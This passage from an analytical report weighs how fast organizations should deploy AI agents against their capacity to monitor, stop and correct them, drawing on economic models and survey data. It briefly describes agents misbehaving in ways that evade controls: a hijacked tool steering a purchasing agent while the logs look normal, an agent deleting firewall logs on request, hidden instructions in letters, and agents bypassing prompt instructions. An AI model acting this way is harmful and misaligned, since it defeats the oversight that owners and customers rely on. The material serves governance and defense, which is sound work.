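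The proposed remedy for governments is to have the regulator first decide whether a product needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide on full release. The nearest equivalent inside a company is to have someone other than the head of claims judge whether the pilot went well, taking customers' losses into account.

### Learning requires someone to notice

The strongest objection to deploying first is that people learn from experience only if they notice what went wrong and write it down. This monitoring and record-keeping is already part of oversight, so an organization that deploys AI without it will not learn from its failures.

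In Gans's model, the planner can treat a quiet first period as evidence of safety because any harm tends to become visible. But wrong refusals often stay hidden, so the insurer would see a quiet quarter whether the agent was excellent or terrible.

Early adopters give some reason to worry. Lazzaro interviewed executives at four companies that rank highly for their use of agents. Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, does not know how many of its workflows now involve agents. Neither does Andy White, who oversees Salesforce's internal use of its own products. Basile said Kyndryl had spent its first year counting agents and found that the number "wasn’t telling me the true story". But a company that cannot list its agents will have trouble tracing a failure to one of them.

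Both companies did learn. White said that Salesforce "chased too much all at once", and the company went from hundreds of agents to a few. The shared lessons in Lazzaro's article are to pick a specific business problem, bring technical and business staff together, and watch the return on investment. These lessons concern whether agents pay off, which is what the companies were measuring, and they would not help an insurer find a customer whom its agent had wronged.

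The mining company Freeport-McMoRan is the better model. It set specific measures for each agent process, and in six months its agents handled about $500 million of sales invoices for one product line. The company now plans to extend the agents to other product lines. Invoices suit learning through use because customers who are overbilled will usually say so.

### How much monitoring is enough to begin

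Advocates of going ahead can accept the objection and reply that a little monitoring is enough for a start. Gans's model offers some support if we drop its assumption that full adoption always reveals the harm. With the same numbers and a system that the planner can withdraw, adopting everywhere at a 28% chance of harm is still worthwhile if she would notice the harm at least about 30% of the time. At a 35% chance of harm, she needs to notice it about 80% of the time. Patchy monitoring is therefore enough when the technology was nearly worth adopting without monitoring, but not when there are serious doubts about the technology.

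A little monitoring could mean that managers are able to answer six questions about any agent in live use, as the software vendor DataRobot proposes in *The first 30 days of agentic AI governance*. The questions are which agent acted, what it had permission to do, what data and tools it used, which policies applied, whether staff can reconstruct its actions, and who can step in right now. DataRobot sells tools for this, but the list is short and fixed, so it avoids the problem of a standard that keeps changing. It also fits BCG's advice to take baseline measurements before deployment.

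Bain's rule of thumb is that building an agent takes about 20% of the work, testing 60% and monitoring 20%, and that monitoring never stops. If that is right, a company that wants to launch as soon as it has built its agent has done about a fifth of the work.

An insurer could also answer all six of DataRobot's questions and still not know whether a particular refusal was right. To find out, someone has to decide the claim again. Checking a sample will usually reveal common errors. If 2% of refusals are wrong and staff decide 150 refusals again, chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, assuming they recognize it. Twenty experienced people could do that in a few days while the agent keeps running.

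Rare errors are harder to find by sampling. If one refusal in a thousand is wrong, the same staff would have to decide roughly 3,000 refusals again to have the same 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The insurer might accept that error rate for a lost suitcase or a cracked window, but it should not accept it for a family whose house has burned down, because sampling would probably find the mistake too late to help them. For claims like that, the agent needs a permission limit from its first day, so that it can recommend a refusal but only a person can issue one.

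## The case for matching the pace to oversight capacity

The insurer's permission limit on house fire claims already follows the third position, which lets different kinds of work adopt AI at different times. Its supporters would use AI now where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, hold it back elsewhere, and widen its use as staff become able to check, stop and repair more of its work. They see oversight as a matter of degree, since the insurer may have enough today for 200 claims a day but far too little for 2,000.

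### Who takes this view

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), compares AI models to employees with access to sensitive systems. An employee might make a mistake or come under an outsider's control, so companies give staff an identity, restrict what they can reach and log what they do. Nadella wants companies to treat models the same way. He argues that someone with the authority should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", and that the controls must sit outside the model so that it cannot alter them.

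Nadella doesn't tell anyone to slow down. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026), Mark Neely, who advises company boards, reads Nadella's argument as a case for adopting AI "the way a bank hires". A bank lets a talented analyst start work without giving her signing rights over its money. Nadella's company, Microsoft, sells both AI and security software, so it benefits if companies adopt quickly and buy controls.

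Stopping an AI agent also doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. If an agent settles 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day and staff take half an hour to notice a fault, they will have 125 decisions to check after they stop it.

Government cybersecurity agencies are stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends deploying agents in phases, expanding their access and autonomy step by step and reducing them after failures. It also recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

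Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, told organizations to "Start small" and "plan for failure", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC considers an agent not ready if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. In August 2026 the NCSC added that organizations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that misbehaves, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports.

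APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, warned them that failing to embrace AI could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. In the same letter, it criticized their governance and risk management for falling behind their use of AI.

These supporters disagree about how much work a well-contained model should be allowed to do. Nadella sets no limit, while the six agencies set a low one.

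### Sorting work by what a mistake would cost

The first step is to decide which work can start now. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates how bad a mistake would be from how likely it is. In the framework, severity depends on how much error the work can tolerate, what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether staff can reverse the changes. Mistakes are more likely when the agent chooses its own steps, when the task is complex, and when the agent reads outside material that could contain an attacker's instructions.

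Dayos, a company that sells AI agents, applied this kind of sorting to its own IT help desk. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, went into a middle tier, where the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos says it will reconsider some of those once safeguards have worked in real use.

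Switching the help desk over took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in license fees. IMDA's account gives no error rates, and Dayos has a product to promote, so the case is better evidence that sorting is practical than that Dayos sorted correctly.

The insurer should also ask whether anyone would notice a mistake in time, since wrong refusals tend to stay hidden. It might let the agent acknowledge claims and request missing documents from the first day. It could then let the agent make small payments under a daily cap, because each overpayment costs a limited sum. A person would have to approve any refusal, and experienced staff would handle claims for burned-down houses until the agent had a long record on smaller ones. The insurer could then start using AI right away while keeping it away from the decisions that could do the most harm.

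### How capacity sets the limit

Within each kind of work, the safe volume depends on how fast staff find mistakes. A rough formula is

undiscovered mistakes = decisions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone finds them

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 1,000 claims a day, gets 2% of them wrong, and staff take ten days to find each wrong decision. At any moment there are about 200 undiscovered mistakes. If the insurer will tolerate only 50, it has to cut the agent to 250 claims a day or find mistakes within two and a half days. Halving the time to discovery would let the insurer double the volume without increasing the number of undiscovered mistakes, so better monitoring also allows it to automate more claims. Software companies use a related limit, the error budget, to decide when to stop releasing changes.

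The insurer also needs enough people to repair 20 wrong decisions every day, and the number of decisions each person can review properly will limit the pace too. If the agent's volume grows faster than the repair team, the backlog of unrepaired decisions grows even when monitoring is excellent.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, expanded access to its AI coding agents as it built the means to oversee them. In October 2025, after testing, it released two agents only to its own developers and only for lower-risk systems. It also blocked the agents from connecting to outside tools through the usual protocol. Meanwhile, it built central logging and monitoring and tried out a controlled route to approved tools. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

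The first phase also showed GovTech that developers had to approve too many individual actions, so it let them run agents in a sealed-off environment where some commands need no approval. GovTech could hardly have learned this by waiting. The program shows that a large organization can build controls while using agents, but IMDA reports no incident figures for it, so it is unclear how much harm the controls prevented.

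### A speed limit that moves with new information

Economists have defended this approach with formal models. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns about harm by waiting, while the planner in Gans's model learns through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows both at once. The two kinds of learning can interact, because a side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology and enough time has passed.

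In one model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back. More of the technology is either always better or always worse, and at first nobody knows which. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator does, but it gives too little weight to the harm or too much to the gains.

The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran it herself with the information she has, and makes that path the firm's limit. The firm may scale up to the limit at no charge but never beyond it. Good news raises the limit, while bad news can only stop it from rising, because scale cannot fall. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

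They prove that it gives the best worst-case result. Each rule is judged by the firm that would leave society worst off under it, whatever that firm's private knowledge and preferences, and the best rule is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The proof has two parts.

First, no rule can guarantee society a better outcome than the regulator would achieve by running the technology herself, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't.

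Second, the speed limit guarantees at least that much. A firm that goes as fast as the limit allows does what the regulator would have done. A firm that goes slower must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see more evidence before committing. Because the firm worries less about harm than society does, any reason strong enough to slow the firm also justifies slowing from society's point of view.

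For example, suppose each unit of use gains 1 if the technology is good and loses 4 if it is bad, and the firm counts only half of the loss. Looking at the current period alone, the firm wants to expand whenever it thinks the chance of harm is below one third, but society would want it to expand only below one fifth. If the firm privately learns that the chance is 40%, it stops, as society would want. If it learns that the chance is 25%, it wants to continue even though society would want it to stop, and the limit restricts how far it can go.

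The limit doesn't force the firm to reveal the 25%. If the regulator still believes the risk is low, her limit may be too loose. The theorem guarantees only that no other rule has a better worst case. A regulator who knew a lot about a particular firm might do better with a rule designed for it.

The main model covers learning but includes no way to make the technology safer. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology become good over time as people develop remedies, which may take longer at larger scale. The same kind of limit is still best when the regulator accounts for this. The extension is closer to the problem of oversight capacity, because the insurer will find it easier to fix its claims process while the agent handles 50 claims a day than when it handles 2,000.

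### When a board sets the limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator and a firm. Part of their argument also applies to the insurer, with the board as the regulator and the head of claims as the firm. The head of claims knows more about the agent than the board does, and if her bonus depends on the cost per claim, she has reason to undercount harm.

The board has some advantages over a regulator. It can cut the agent from 1,000 claims a day to 200 tomorrow, which is not possible in the model. This makes learning by doing less dangerous and lets the board raise its limits earlier, provided that the company still has the staff and systems to go back. The board can also demand logs and commission its own audits, so it doesn't have to accept knowing less than the manager.

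In the model, a firm never does harm by going slower than the limit, but a department might. A head of claims may hold back because the agent threatens her team's jobs, or because she dislikes the software. The board would then be wrong to treat her caution as evidence of danger, and customers would wait longer for no benefit. A board needs to ask why any department stays far below its limit.

The model's regulator also cares about everyone's losses. A board that cares mainly about the company will set its limit too high to protect customers, even though the theorem shows that the limit protects the company from its manager.

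A regulator's limit needs enforcement, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set such limits and how to monitor them. Inside a company, engineers can build the limit into the payment system, so that with a limit of 200 claims it rejects the 201st. IMDA similarly advises organizations to enforce human approval in the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

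### Deploying, piloting and waiting compared

A speed limit restricts how fast use can grow, but a company must also choose whether to start with full deployment or a pilot. Tewari, whose model showed that fast progress can be a reason to wait, also compares the two. He discloses that his investment firm focuses on AI and business software and may hold investments that the subject affects. His numbers are illustrative, but anyone can check the algebra.

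In his model, a company earns A × k × m in each period from an AI system in full use. A is the economic importance of the task, k is the company's present skill at using AI, and m is the capability of today's AI. Installing the system costs I, which the company can't get back. In the next period, AI will have capability M, which nobody knows yet. Without discounting, the three choices are worth:

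Deploy now: A × k × m − I + A × (k + d) × (m + ρ × (average M − m))

Wait: the average of max(A × k × M − I, 0)

Pilot: −p + the average of max(A × (k + ℓ) × M − I, 0)

As before, d is the skill gained from full deployment and ρ is the share of later progress that a system installed today can absorb. The new symbols are ℓ, the skill gained from the pilot, and p, the pilot's cost. The "max" means the company deploys later only if that is profitable, and otherwise drops the idea and gets zero.

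Suppose A, k and m all equal 1, so the system would earn 1 in the first period. In the next period, AI either stays at 1 or rises to 3, with equal probability. Installation costs 2, the pilot costs 0.2, d is 0.2, and ℓ is 0.5.

| Choice | First period | Second period, AI stays at 1 | Second period, AI reaches 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pilot | −0.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
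| Deploy, absorbing a quarter of progress | −1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Deploy, absorbing all progress | −1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

A company that waits installs the system only if AI reaches 3, and then earns 3 − 2 = 1. A company that pilots has a skill of 1.5 by then, so it earns 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. That added skill is why the small pilot is worth so much. A company that deploys at once loses 1 in the first period and makes up for it later, by an amount that depends on ρ, the share of later progress the system can absorb. With these numbers, deploying at once beats the pilot only if ρ is more than about 71%.

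The pilot's advantage depends on what the company learns from it. If ℓ were zero, the pilot would be worth only 0.3, less than waiting. At the assumed ℓ of 0.5, the company should be willing to pay up to 0.75 for it.

Tewari accounts for competition by subtracting a penalty for delay from the values of waiting and piloting. Where the installed system absorbs a quarter of progress, a company running a pilot would have to lose more than 0.55 to competitors before deploying at once became the better choice. Waiting and deploying are tied in that case, so any loss to competitors makes deploying better than waiting. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against waiting than against piloting.

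Tewari leaves out losses from incidents, such as wrong payments, lawsuits and repair work. Adding them matters most in the last row, where deploying looked best. Let L be the total loss that the company expects from deploying without controls. If it uses the pilot period to build those controls and they work, the pilot is better when

1.4 − L < 1.05

or when L is above 0.35, which is about a third of what the system earns in its first period. If the controls cost another 0.1 to build, the threshold rises to 0.45.

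If the pilot builds no controls at all, the insurer runs the same risk later, but only for one period and only if AI has improved enough to make deployment worthwhile. Assuming equal losses in each period, the pilot is then better when L is above about 0.47. L counts only the insurer's own losses, so including the harm to customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused would make L larger and strengthen the case for the pilot.

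The model has only two periods, and Tewari treats the pilot's lessons as certain, although real pilots often disappoint. His pilot also brings in no revenue. An insurer that lets its agent handle 50 real claims a day saves some work while it learns, so a staged rollout can be worth more than the pilot in the table, as long as mistakes on those claims cost little.

### When the tiers are wrong

Sorting by risk works only if people judge the risk correctly. In a scenario that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes and approvals. A tool that was low-risk on its own became dangerous when it was connected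 to the agent.

Dayos's tiers may have a similar problem. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, resetting it again won't recover any files the impostor copied.

Supporters of the middle position can reply that organizations should rate each action by the worst outcome it could lead to, including through anything connected to it, and put doubtful cases in the higher tier. They should also audit the lowest tier, as Dayos does, since nobody checks that work as it happens. Ratings go out of date, so IMDA recommends a new review after changes such as a new model, a modified tool or a decline in performance.

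Both rival positions have the same problem. Waiting requires judging when the controls are good enough, and going ahead requires one judgment about all the work at once. With a cap of 50 claims a day, a wrong rating also affects fewer people than it would at 2,000. This reply is weak for rare disasters, which need a permission limit like the one on house fires.

### When the stages become formalities

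A company may fully intend to stop if the results are bad, then move from stage to stage on schedule because nobody wants to be the one to stop. The person who decides whether the agent has succeeded is often a manager who wants it to succeed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo have a partial answer. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator still has reason to follow it later, whatever has happened since. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, their speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Other rules with the same guarantee reward the firm for scaling up towards the limit. The regulator would later want to cancel those rewards, because without them the firm is more likely to stop when it has private bad news.

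A board should therefore not pay a manager a bonus for using her full allowance of claims. But the theorem assumes that the regulator keeps caring about harm and acting on what she learns, and a busy board may not do that after a quiet year.

Tewari recommends deciding in advance which observable result turns a pilot into a full deployment and which one ends it. The insurer could recheck 300 randomly chosen refusals and raise the limit only if it finds no more than one wrong. If reviewers recognize every mistake, an agent that gets 2% of its refusals wrong has less than a 2% chance of passing, while one that gets 0.2% wrong has about an 88% chance. But if managers repeat the test until the agent passes, the less accurate agent has about an 8% chance of passing within five attempts. The rule should include what happens after a failure, such as a return to the previous limit and a month of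 repairs before another test.

A rule also needs a workable alternative. Tewari notes that deciding in stages preserves a valuable option only if the company can walk away, its losses are limited, and the later decision is still open. If the insurer dismisses its claims handlers during the first stage, it can't fall back on them if it fails the second.

Human checks can become formalities too. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If reviewers approve every recommendation within seconds, the board should not count their approvals as evidence for expanding the agent's use.

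### When small permissions add up

Permissions that are sensible individually may be unsafe in combination. An agent that can only read customer records or only send email can do little damage, but an agent with both permissions can send the records to a stranger. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so a manager who approves each new permission separately checks very little of what the agent can do.

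An AI agent can also let people do things their own permissions forbid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee without special rights asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, although the employee could not have done so directly. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy".

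Nadella's comparison with employees is helpful here but incomplete. An employee who received that request might ask why anyone wanted the logs deleted. A company can give an agent an identity and a job description, but the six agencies warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

The practical response is to limit agents' total access. Besides narrow access, the agencies recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is finished, and forbidding agents to change their own permissions. They also recommend separating agents with different functions and strictly controlling how one hands work to another. At the insurer, the agent that reads customers' letters could pass a proposed payment to a second system, which would check the amount and the account before releasing the money. An attacker who hid instructions in a letter would then have to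 get past both the agent and the second system.

Each new permission should also have an end date. The insurer might grant the claims agent access to customers' bank details for three months, after which the access lapses unless someone other than the head of claims reviews all the agent's permissions and renews it.

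## What surveys show about the gap between AI use and oversight

Few large organizations control their AI agents closely. In a survey on trust in AI agents that EY (2026) published in December, only 6% of respondents said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

Most figures on oversight come from surveys like this one, in which executives describe their own organizations and the sponsor sells services to improve oversight. The sponsor gains if the gap between use and oversight looks wide, while executives have reason to overstate their controls. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so small differences between percentages deserve little weight.

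### How large the gap is

*Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 chief information officers, chief technology officers and other senior technology executives in 19 industries. IBM, which sells cloud computing, AI and consulting, ran the survey with the forecasting company Oxford Economics from January to April 2026. Of these executives, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their governance, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of AI agents they expected within a year.

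The 77% figure shows that the gap is common but not how wide it is, because executives could agree that adoption is outpacing governance whether their controls are a month behind or don't exist at all. The 11% figure is low partly because "fully prepared" is a demanding standard, and a careful executive might not claim to meet it even with good controls.

A larger survey had similar results. The research company Vanson Bourne polled 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and 87% said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. Pogorelec quotes the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but does not say who paid for the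 poll.

The same poll found that 87% wanted faster authorization of AI projects. Of those, 91% also wanted more effective control, which implies that only about 60% of the other respondents did. Executives who feel held up by reviews apparently don't think the reviews protect them either. In a survey by the software company OneTrust, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026).

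The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), released in September 2026, covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. EY sells audits, consulting and reviews of AI systems. The survey found that 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. At least 24% therefore had a policy but could not detect such agents.

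Some companies also deliberately break their own rules. In the same survey, 47% of executives knew that their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster, which *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports. The figure covers only the cases these executives knew about. Even if EY had picked the companies at random, a sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

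*The velocity paradox*, EY's poll of 500 US technology leaders published in March 2026, reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. Yet 70% of the leaders said they managed AI approvals and limits centrally, so departments evidently don't always use a central approval process when one exists.

### Which parts are missing

The December survey has the most detail on agents. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders, and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organizations and sign contracts at 19%. Only 6% had full controls, so at least 35% let agents make or approve material decisions without full controls.

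Grant Thornton, which sells accounting and advisory services, surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026 for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). Three in four said their board had approved major AI investments, but 48% said the board had set no expectations for governing AI, and only 20% had a tested plan for responding when AI fails.

IBM also studies data breaches every year with the Ponemon Institute, a research organization. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarizes this year's results from 602 organizations that had suffered a breach. Only 40% reported using access controls on their AI models and data.

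The table sets results from these surveys beside the seven parts of oversight capacity.

| Part of oversight capacity | What respondents reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Register of systems | 26% cannot detect unauthorized agents | EY, September |
| Named owner | 37% say AI has confused who owns a decision | Vanson Bourne |
| Limits on access | 40% use access controls on AI models and data | IBM breach study |
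| Monitoring | 52% have real-time oversight of most or all agents | EY, December |
| Human review | 45% believe staff use AI output without checking it | Vanson Bourne |
| A way to stop and roll back | 65% can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | EY, December |
| Incident response | 20% have tested a plan for AI failures | Grant Thornton |

The surveys asked different people different questions, so the rows can't be ranked. EY's December figures are comparable with one another, though, and they suggest that the difficulty lies in detection and recovery. About two thirds of organizations can stop an agent and half can watch most of their agents live, but only 6% can also detect problems and recover from them across most of their agents.

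The low figure for tested plans is the hardest to excuse because an insurer can rehearse a shutdown in an afternoon, while good monitoring may take a year to build.

In Grant Thornton's survey, only 5% let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, far below EY's 41%. Some of the difference may reflect rapid change during 2026, but most of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. An agent can make a "material" decision that a person then reviews, and many material decisions are not high-stakes. A manager can better compare her company with others using a survey that asks about a specific power, such as signing contracts, because respondents are more likely to understand the question in the same way.

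These figures are also weak evidence about small firms. IBM's respondents came from organizations with average revenue or budgets of $14.4 billion. In the Vanson Bourne poll, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted better control, compared with 70% of larger ones. The gap may therefore be even wider among companies too small to be in any of these samples, although those companies may also use fewer agents.

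### How well executives know their own controls

Executives who say their organizations are ready may not have checked. Pogorelec points out that the Vanson Bourne respondents were managers describing their own teams, so their answers reflect what they believe is running. *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2026) covers a survey in which top executives were more confident about AI's accuracy than the practitioners who work with it.

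The compliance auditor Schellman compared how many enterprises said they were ready for an AI audit with how many actually were. According to O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, 74% said they were ready but only 27% were. At least 47% of enterprises therefore said they were ready when they weren't, which is nearly two thirds of those that made the claim.

The size of this gap depends on what an organization must have to count as ready. Schellman sells audits, so it has an interest in a strict definition. But a looser definition would have to nearly triple the 27% counted as ready to close the gap.

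Grant Thornton asked a similar question and found less confidence. In its survey, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The two results are less contradictory than they look, since an executive can call her company ready and still be nervous about facing an outside auditor by a set deadline. Grant Thornton's question was more specific, so it probably drew more honest answers.

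### Counting incidents

The 2,000 technology executives IBM (2026) surveyed reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents per organization in the previous year. IBM defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct. Staff needed more than four hours to contain 17% of these incidents, or about nine per organization.

For the number of agents in use, 54 incidents a year is suspiciously low. Respondents expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than when they were surveyed, so they had about 1,200 at the time. IBM says that each agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 each, 1,200 agents would make about 44 million decisions a year, or about 800,000 for every incident. The insurer's agent, settling 2,000 claims a day with 2% of them wrong, would make more than 54 mistakes by the end of its second day.

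Agents are very unlikely to be that reliable. The 54 are better understood as the failures that somebody noticed, corrected and remembered when answering the survey. The true number of mistakes could be thousands of times higher, though most may be trivial.

The estimate of 1,200 agents is rough. IBM also reports expected growth of 60% to 87% in each region, which doesn't fit with 38% overall unless the regional figures average each company's percentage growth. Using the higher growth rates would lower the estimate to about 900 or 1,000 agents but wouldn't change the conclusion.

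It is also unclear how many incidents caused each kind of harm. IBM reports that 37% exposed data or breached security and 33% caused failures to spread between systems. The press release lists these percentages under severe incidents, which would mean about three data exposures or security breaches a year at an average organization. The full report can also be read as applying them to all 54 incidents, which would mean 20.

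In EY's surveys, the share of organizations reporting AI problems depends heavily on what counts as a problem. In the December survey, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past 12 months that required someone to step in, though EY did not ask how severe the problems were. In the September survey, 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects. The 99% figure is much less useful to a manager because only about 18 of the 1,754 organizations had no problem or near miss, too few to learn whether good controls prevent them.

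Better monitoring also raises the number of reported incidents. An insurer that starts rechecking 150 refusals a month will report more wrong refusals, even though its agent is no worse. Comparisons of incident numbers can therefore make careful organizations look worse than careless ones.

### IBM's claim about built-in controls

IBM nevertheless reports much better results for organizations with "orchestrated control", where engineers build limits into the systems, than for those that rely on manual governance such as committees and approvals. The first group runs 16 times as many agents, has operating margins 18% higher, and spends "4x less" of its AI budget.

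The IBM Institute for Business Value sorted the organizations by scoring them on seven features: ownership, access controls, activity monitoring, override mechanisms, risk assessment before deployment, rollback procedures and a formal governance framework. The list resembles the seven parts of oversight capacity but omits a register of systems and a practised incident response.

The institute then used structural equation modeling, a statistical method for measuring something that nobody can observe directly. In its simplest form, the model for each feature is

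answer = weight × governance maturity + remainder

The model gives each organization one hidden score for governance maturity. A feature's weight shows how closely it goes with that score, and the remainder is everything else that affects the answer. The weights depend on which answers tend to occur together. If organizations with rollback procedures usually have activity monitoring and named owners too, all three features get large weights, and an organization that has them gets a high score. IBM used the scores to place organizations on a scale from reactive to engineered control.

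The method is a sensible way to combine seven answers into one score, but it doesn't show why the answers are correlated. Good governance would produce that pattern, and so would a large budget or an executive who tends to answer yes to every question.

A high score alongside high margins also doesn't mean that the controls raised the margins. Well-run companies may be better at both. Suppose half of all companies are well run and earn a margin of 13.2%, while the other half earn 10%. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run companies and 20% of the others build good controls, and that the controls have no effect on profit. Companies with good controls would then average a margin of 12.6%, and those without would average 10.6%. That is a difference of 18%, the same as IBM's.

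Profits could also lead to controls, rather than the reverse, because a profitable company can afford engineers to build them. IBM acknowledges that its report shows associations and doesn't prove causality. The report describes no adjustment for a company's size, industry or past profits, which would at least have addressed the most obvious alternative explanations.

The figure of 16 times as many agents may also be inflated, because companies with built-in controls are more likely to have a complete count. Where teams deploy agents faster than the IT department can track them, the department will report too few. If IBM's figures for agents and spending cover the same things, the better-controlled companies also spend 1/64 as much of their AI budget on each agent. The two groups probably count different things as agents, or some of the better-controlled companies run large numbers of very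 simple ones, since good governance is unlikely to make an agent that much cheaper.

IBM's choice of comparison also makes the difference look larger. IBM found that organizations that combine good governance with adaptable infrastructure and disciplined investment run only 2.6 times as many agents. The figure of 16 is probably higher because it comes from comparing the top of the scale with the bottom and leaving out the middle.

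The more relevant claim for the insurer is that organizations with built-in controls have 25% fewer incidents. IBM does not say whether that means fewer in total or fewer per agent. If these are the organizations with 16 times as many agents, 25% fewer in total would mean about 95% fewer incidents per agent, while 25% fewer per agent would mean 12 times as many incidents overall. A board should know which is meant before it treats built-in controls as a reason to expand.

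### Other comparisons of strong and weak controls

EY's December survey makes a clearer comparison, separating the 6% with monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents from everyone else.

| Reported by respondents | Full controls | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped every incorrect agent action before it took effect (among those that had seen one) | 77% | 62% |
| Would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% |
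| Would let agents handle regulatory filings without prior human approval | 46% | 24% |
| Named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |

Six percent of 1,754 is about 105 organizations. With a group that small, the survey's 15-point difference in the first row is a rough estimate. The true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 23 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

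The first row may understate the effect of controls, because an organization with weak monitoring will miss some of the incorrect actions that took effect and can report in good faith that it stopped every one. It may instead overstate the effect, because the same executives rated both their controls and their results, and someone with a generous view of one will probably have a generous view of the other. Even in the best-controlled group, 23% had let at least one incorrect action through.

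The second and third rows fit the argument for matching the pace of adoption to oversight capacity, since organizations with more control are more willing to let agents act alone. They could also reflect overconfidence. If an executive lets agents handle payments because she believes her company has full controls, and those controls are weaker than she thinks, the company could lose more than one that never let agents handle payments.

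EY (2025) reported a similar pattern a year earlier in a survey of 975 top executives in 21 countries. Executives at organizations with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. EY described the relationship as a correlation, and the same alternative explanations apply.

In Grant Thornton's survey, 58% of organizations with AI fully integrated into their work reported revenue growth from AI, and 74% were very confident of passing a governance audit. Among those still running pilots, the figures were 15% and 7%. These results don't establish Grant Thornton's conclusion that the fully integrated organizations "built the infrastructure first" and then grew.

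Grant Thornton surveyed organizations at different stages of AI adoption, each only once, so its results don't show whether confidence in oversight came before integration or after it. An advocate of deploying early would predict the same results, because organizations would become confident in their oversight by using AI widely. The gap in revenue growth is also unsurprising, since a pilot that handles 50 claims a day isn't meant to raise revenue. To separate these explanations, Grant Thornton would have to survey the same organizations again and see whether confidence rose before or after integration.

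Neely reports that in EY's September survey, 92% of organizations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review (an independent check of the system and its controls) found problems, and that the reviews later changed deployment decisions. This is more direct evidence than any comparison of profits, because the review comes before the decision and the people involved know why they changed their minds.

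EY sells such reviews, and a careful reviewer will find something wrong with almost any complex system. The 92% figure would be more useful if EY had separated trivial problems from those serious enough to stop a launch. Neely suggests that organizations ask when an assurance review last changed one of their deployment decisions. If the answer is "never," he would take that as a sign that nobody has tested the controls.

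### Access controls and the base rate

In IBM's breach study, about one in five of the 602 organizations had suffered an AI-related breach, which IBM defines as an attack on AI models or applications. Among the organizations breached this way, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. IBM sells data security software that helps companies restrict access.

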